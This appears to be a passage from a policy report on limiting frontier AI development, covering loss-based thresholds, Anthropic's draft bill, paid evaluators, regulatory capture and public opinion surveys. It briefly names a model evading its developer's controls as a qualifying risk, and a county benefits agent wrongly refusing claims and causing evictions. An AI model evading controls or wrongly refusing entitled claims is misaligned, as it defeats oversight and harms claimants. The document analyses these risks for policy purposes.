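Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

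Loss is a better indicator of the result of training than computing power, though computing power is easier to count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines them partly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A law based on that threshold could therefore fail to cover some of the most advanced models.

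Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models could both have a perplexity of 5 even if only one had learned to run a benefits office unsupervised for a week. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since that would improve a model's abilities without counting towards the limit.

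These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that, so the companies disagree about less than it seems. A limit on capability would also do little for the county, where even a weak model can cause evictions if it is allowed to refuse claims.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Anthropic has accepted a different disadvantage by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy it. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also called for a "speed limit" on AI development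 and announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not one that takes longer to appear.

Outsiders currently have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would check safety practices and report incidents. Outsiders would then know much more about the dangers, but that knowledge alone would not give them the power to stop them.

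### What a government would have to prove

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and much of the argument that followed was about that power. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of one of two outcomes:

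- more than $1 billion in damage
- death or serious injury to more than 50 people

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government would need to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

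"Imminent" may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within two years. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a small chance spread over two years is not imminent. Most of the harms in this report would not qualify at all. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from people on benefits, but it would not qualify because it involved neither a weapon nor a cyberattack.

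The draft's language resembles that of California's SB 53, which uses similar figures for deaths and damage to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and report. Using such figures to restrict when a government may act is a much bigger step, because the high threshold that limits companies' paperwork would then also prevent the government from acting on a dangerous product that falls below it.

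Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of the listed kinds, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. They would not need a licence, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition rules out a bribe, but an evaluator could still favour a company in the hope of being hired again. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the evaluator and billing the company.

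Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. He argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today, because a law that lists the only grounds for blocking a model might rule out others the government could have used. Hashim also feared that passing a weak bill now would prevent a stronger one later.

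The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company has apparently not published a new version. The wording matters because states, not Congress, have set most of the American limits on therapy, insurance decisions and driverless cars.

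There is a decent case for making a government go to court before blocking a model, because officials who could block any model they called dangerous might also block one whose answers annoyed them. But a judge protects against that abuse even if the test is less strict than "imminent". Congress could let the government impose a two-week halt on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for anything longer. The five-minute trading halts on stock exchanges are similar.

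### Does regulation serve the companies it regulates?

Dickinson would prefer Congress to pass very few such laws. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on public choice theory, which treats lawmakers and officials as people with interests of their own. It predicts regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. A large company cares a lot about a rule that costs it millions, while each voter barely notices. Regulators also lack expertise, so they ask the companies for advice, and the companies recommend rules that match their existing practices. If the resulting audit costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.02% of a company's annual revenue when that revenue is $10 billion, but 40% when it is $5 million.

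California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is Dickinson's main example. Legislators rushed to pass it to head off a ballot initiative funded by a property developer, and they used some wording from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that the law still expanded people's rights and led other places to consider similar laws.

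AI companies try to influence the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have led lobbying efforts through Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours industry-friendly policies, and that Brockman has been a major donor. The proposal Brockman signed in November may still be sincere, but this lobbying is a good reason to want someone else to write the final version. Illinois's limits on AI therapy follow a different pattern from the privacy act, because the incumbents who gain from them are licensed therapists rather than technology companies.

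Dickinson's second complaint is that laws become outdated. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into important computers. Ten years later it extended the law to almost any machine connected to the internet. Some courts then read it so broadly that an employee who checked personal email at work might have committed a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021. An agency can rarely update its rules quickly either, because it has to analyse costs, take comments and prepare for lawsuits.

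The third complaint is that officials can't know enough to write good rules. For driverless cars, they would need to understand the sensors and software, and how much risk people in each town will accept for a quicker journey. Much of that knowledge doesn't exist until people make the choice. Dickinson concludes that regulation should come mainly from general law on injury, fraud and contracts, which courts would adapt case by case.

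Bommasani and colleagues start from the same uncertainty and reach a different conclusion. They cite the "evidence dilemma" described by an international panel of AI experts, in which acting early may produce useless rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Early choices also tend to last, as they did when engineers designed the internet without foreseeing many of its risks. Companies may also hide what they know. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies' internal documents recorded the risks of climate change.

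Bommasani and colleagues propose rules that produce evidence. Governments could make companies publish information about their models, protect employees who report dangers, give outside researchers access, and collect reports of harm after release. These rules would make regulators less dependent on what companies choose to tell them, which is one of the main causes of regulatory capture. Bommasani and colleagues also cite seat belt requirements and building codes as rules that helped the public without stifling industry.

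Dickinson's argument works well against detailed rules with no end date. A sunset clause would have forced Congress to reconsider the computer fraud law long before 2021. The argument works less well against a limit that prevents irreversible harm, such as an eviction, because courts mostly act afterwards. Courts are also slow, and they disagreed for decades about what the computer fraud law meant before the Supreme Court settled it. If lawmakers do nothing, limits written entirely by the companies themselves fill some of the gap.

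### When holding back only moves the activity

A limit can also fail because somebody else ignores it. If one company withholds an agent, its customers may buy a rival's, and if one country stops its laboratories, the researchers may move. OpenAI expects that models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, will get closer to the capabilities of today's leading models, and that dangerous capabilities therefore "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

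Holding back can even increase the harm if less careful rivals take over the work. Suppose a company withholds an agent that would have made 100 serious mistakes. If rivals take over 80% of the work and make 1.5 times as many mistakes per task, they will make 120 (100 × 0.8 × 1.5). If they take over only 60%, they will make 90. A company that uses this argument to justify a release should therefore be able to estimate how much of the work rivals would take over and how their mistake rate compares with its own. The argument is weaker if rivals are just as careful.

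Companies or countries could agree on limits. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body would need access to laboratories in countries that distrust one another. Among American companies, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. This may be less of a problem if each company adopts a limit by itself, as Pachocki suggests.

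The objection mostly fails for local services. A family in the county can't apply for housing support in Shanghai, and a passenger in San Francisco can't take a driverless taxi that operates only in Texas. If the county limits its agent, caseworkers handle the claims, and residents are protected whatever other counties do. State law similarly protects a patient in California when an insurer makes a decision about them, because it applies to the health plan wherever its software runs.

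Limits on automation in licensed professions are only partly enforceable. Illinois can fine a company that sells AI therapy to its residents, and a clinic there has to obey because it needs its licences. But someone in Chicago can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about panic attacks, and the state would struggle to stop a foreign company with no office or bank account in the United States. Limits at ports are also partly enforceable, because ships must unload somewhere near their customers, but some cargo for Chicago could go through Canada if American ports became too expensive.

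The effect of acting alone also depends on where the harm comes from. A model trained in another country can still help someone attack a hospital's computers, so one country's restraint does little to protect its own hospitals. Wrongful refusals in the county happen because the county uses the agent, so the county can limit them itself. Competition is therefore a serious objection to one company or country pausing frontier model development alone, but a weak reason for a benefits office to skip a trial.

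### Public support for going slower

In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% of U.S. adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts.

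The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey asked 2,000 American adults about a more extreme technology, superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought that developers should never build it or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits and chose the questions, but Gallup's result is consistent with this finding. Opinion was more evenly divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

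These answers show broad support for safety rules, but they are weaker evidence that people want a slower rollout of any particular service. Gallup asked about developing AI, not about using it in a benefits office, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing safety. The county could ask the people in its backlog whether they would wait another six weeks for a caseworker to decide their claim.
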